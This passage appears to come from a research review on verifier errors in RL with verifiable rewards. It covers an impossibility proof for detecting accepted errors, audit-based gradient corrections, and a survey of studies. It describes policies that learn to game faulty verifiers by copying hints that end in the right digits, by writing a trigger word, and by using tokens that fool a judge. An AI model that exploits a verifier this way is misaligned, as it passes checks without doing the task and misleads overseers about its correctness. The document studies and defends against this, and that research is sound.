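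Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method based on the verifier's feedback alone can guarantee detecting that the verifier accepts wrong outputs. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, and compare this case with a world where the prompts, policy and verifier are the same but everything the verifier accepts is correct. With the same random choices, the training runs in both worlds sample the same first output, get the same verdict and make the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two training records are identical, including all the outputs, probabilities and gradients. A monitor that reads only this record must sound the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

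Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help to find them, because the record can be the same whether a particular output is right or wrong. Suppose that two kinds of output, A and B, pass the checks, and that the record would be the same if only A were correct or if only B were. Any update that suppresses B would remove errors in the first case and correct outputs in the second. No adjustment can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs.

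Moya and colleagues stress that this rules out guarantees that hold for every possible assignment of correct labels. Knowledge of the task can make detection possible by excluding some assignments. Novelty detection could help in the same way. Unfamiliar wording in the training record doesn't by itself show that an output is wrong, so a novelty penalty adds the assumption that unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong, and it works only as well as that assumption holds.

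They also analyse when accepted errors spread. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct output, $p_H$ that of an accepted error, and $p = p_G + p_H$ the total acceptance rate. In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible outputs (correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected), each with its own adjustable score. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

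Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so whichever is more common grows faster. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so learning to give correct answers may also make accepted errors more likely. In one simulation, where errors made up 30% of accepted outputs at the start, correctness rose for a while and then fell, although the acceptance rate kept rising. When errors started at 10%, correctness rose throughout the run.

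### Correcting the update with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted output is really correct, so it adds the missing information. Moya and colleagues audit a random share $\rho$ of accepted outputs and use the errors they find to estimate $h$, the direction in which the probability of accepted errors rises fastest. Each error counts $1/\rho$ times to make up for the outputs they didn't audit. They then subtract from each update a multiple of

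$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the acceptance rate rises fastest. Because $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, a small step along it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Any resulting fall in accepted errors must then be matched by an equal rise in correct outputs. Moya and colleagues call the desired result selective control: errors fall and correct outputs rise. They prove that the correction achieves it at the current policy if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's own push towards errors and if audits can reach every accepted error.

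To test this, they trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right pair but was otherwise wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failures. The table shows results on new prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

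| Method | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with $v$ subtracted | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with $v$ subtracted | About a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with $h$ subtracted | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with $h$ subtracted | About a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took 72 audits per run on average and worked almost as well as auditing them all. The simpler correction, which subtracts $h$ directly, ended about as well as the perpendicular version but improved more slowly. After five rounds, 66% of its outputs were correct, compared with 85% for the perpendicular version.

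The task was favourable to audits because it had one obvious exploit and the auditor never erred. The policy had also already learned the correct method, so training only had to shift it from one known behaviour to another. A longer run would need many more audits. With 1,000 steps of 256 outputs each and 90% of outputs accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs would take 57,600 audits.

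Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder kind of audit, in which a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using it at one step in ten was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every other step. In most cases, the policies kept writing the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, which gave no training signal, so the policies learned only from the perfect verifier.

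Abstention could help decide what to audit. Moya and colleagues' estimate stays unbiased with unequal audit rates, as long as every accepted output has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. In the invented example, suppose the verifier gives its usual verdicts but also flags unfamiliar arguments. It accepts 470 familiar arguments, 20 of them wrong, and 150 unfamiliar ones, 60 of them wrong. Auditing half of the unfamiliar acceptances and 5% of the familiar ones takes about 99 audits and finds 31 errors on average. Spreading the same number of audits evenly would find about 13. But each familiar error found would count as 20, which makes the estimate noisy. Auditing only the flagged arguments would leave the familiar errors undetected. Gupta and Joshi cite related evidence from a study that used the policy's own majority answers as the answer key. Obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems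 prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

The proof of selective control assumes that the verifier accepts every correct output, so it doesn't cover a verifier that scores abstentions as rejections. If the verifier also rejects correct outputs, accepted errors and total correctness can both fall. A developer would also have to audit some of the withheld arguments.

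### Patterns across studies and the limits of the evidence

Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, as Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic. In one study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% without flips. But false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Not every systematic false positive is of this kind. In one programming study, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps.

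Defences against exploitable errors also tend to leave others. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers retrained it on tokens known to fool it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's false positives had caused, but a new search found tokens that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The reliance on Qwen matters because one of its mathematics models improved by 21 points on a standard benchmark with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. The reason is still disputed,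 but it may partly be that the model had already seen the problems. A method tested only on such a model can look useful even if its reward carries no information.

One study suggests that when a verifier's signal is weak, soft abstention, which lowers a doubtful output's influence, works better than hard abstention, which removes the output. The study trained policies on their own majority answers, and a second verifier was right in only 25% to 39% of the cases it approved. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while discarding the unapproved answers made results worse. However, the policies weren't trained to fool the second verifier.

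Gupta and Joshi sort the remedies into ten families, from better judges to hardened test environments, and abstention by the verifier is not one of them. The closest common practice is to leave an answer out of the training update if it reaches the length limit before it finishes, since there is nothing to check. Some developers do this, and others score such answers as failures. Leaving them out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.
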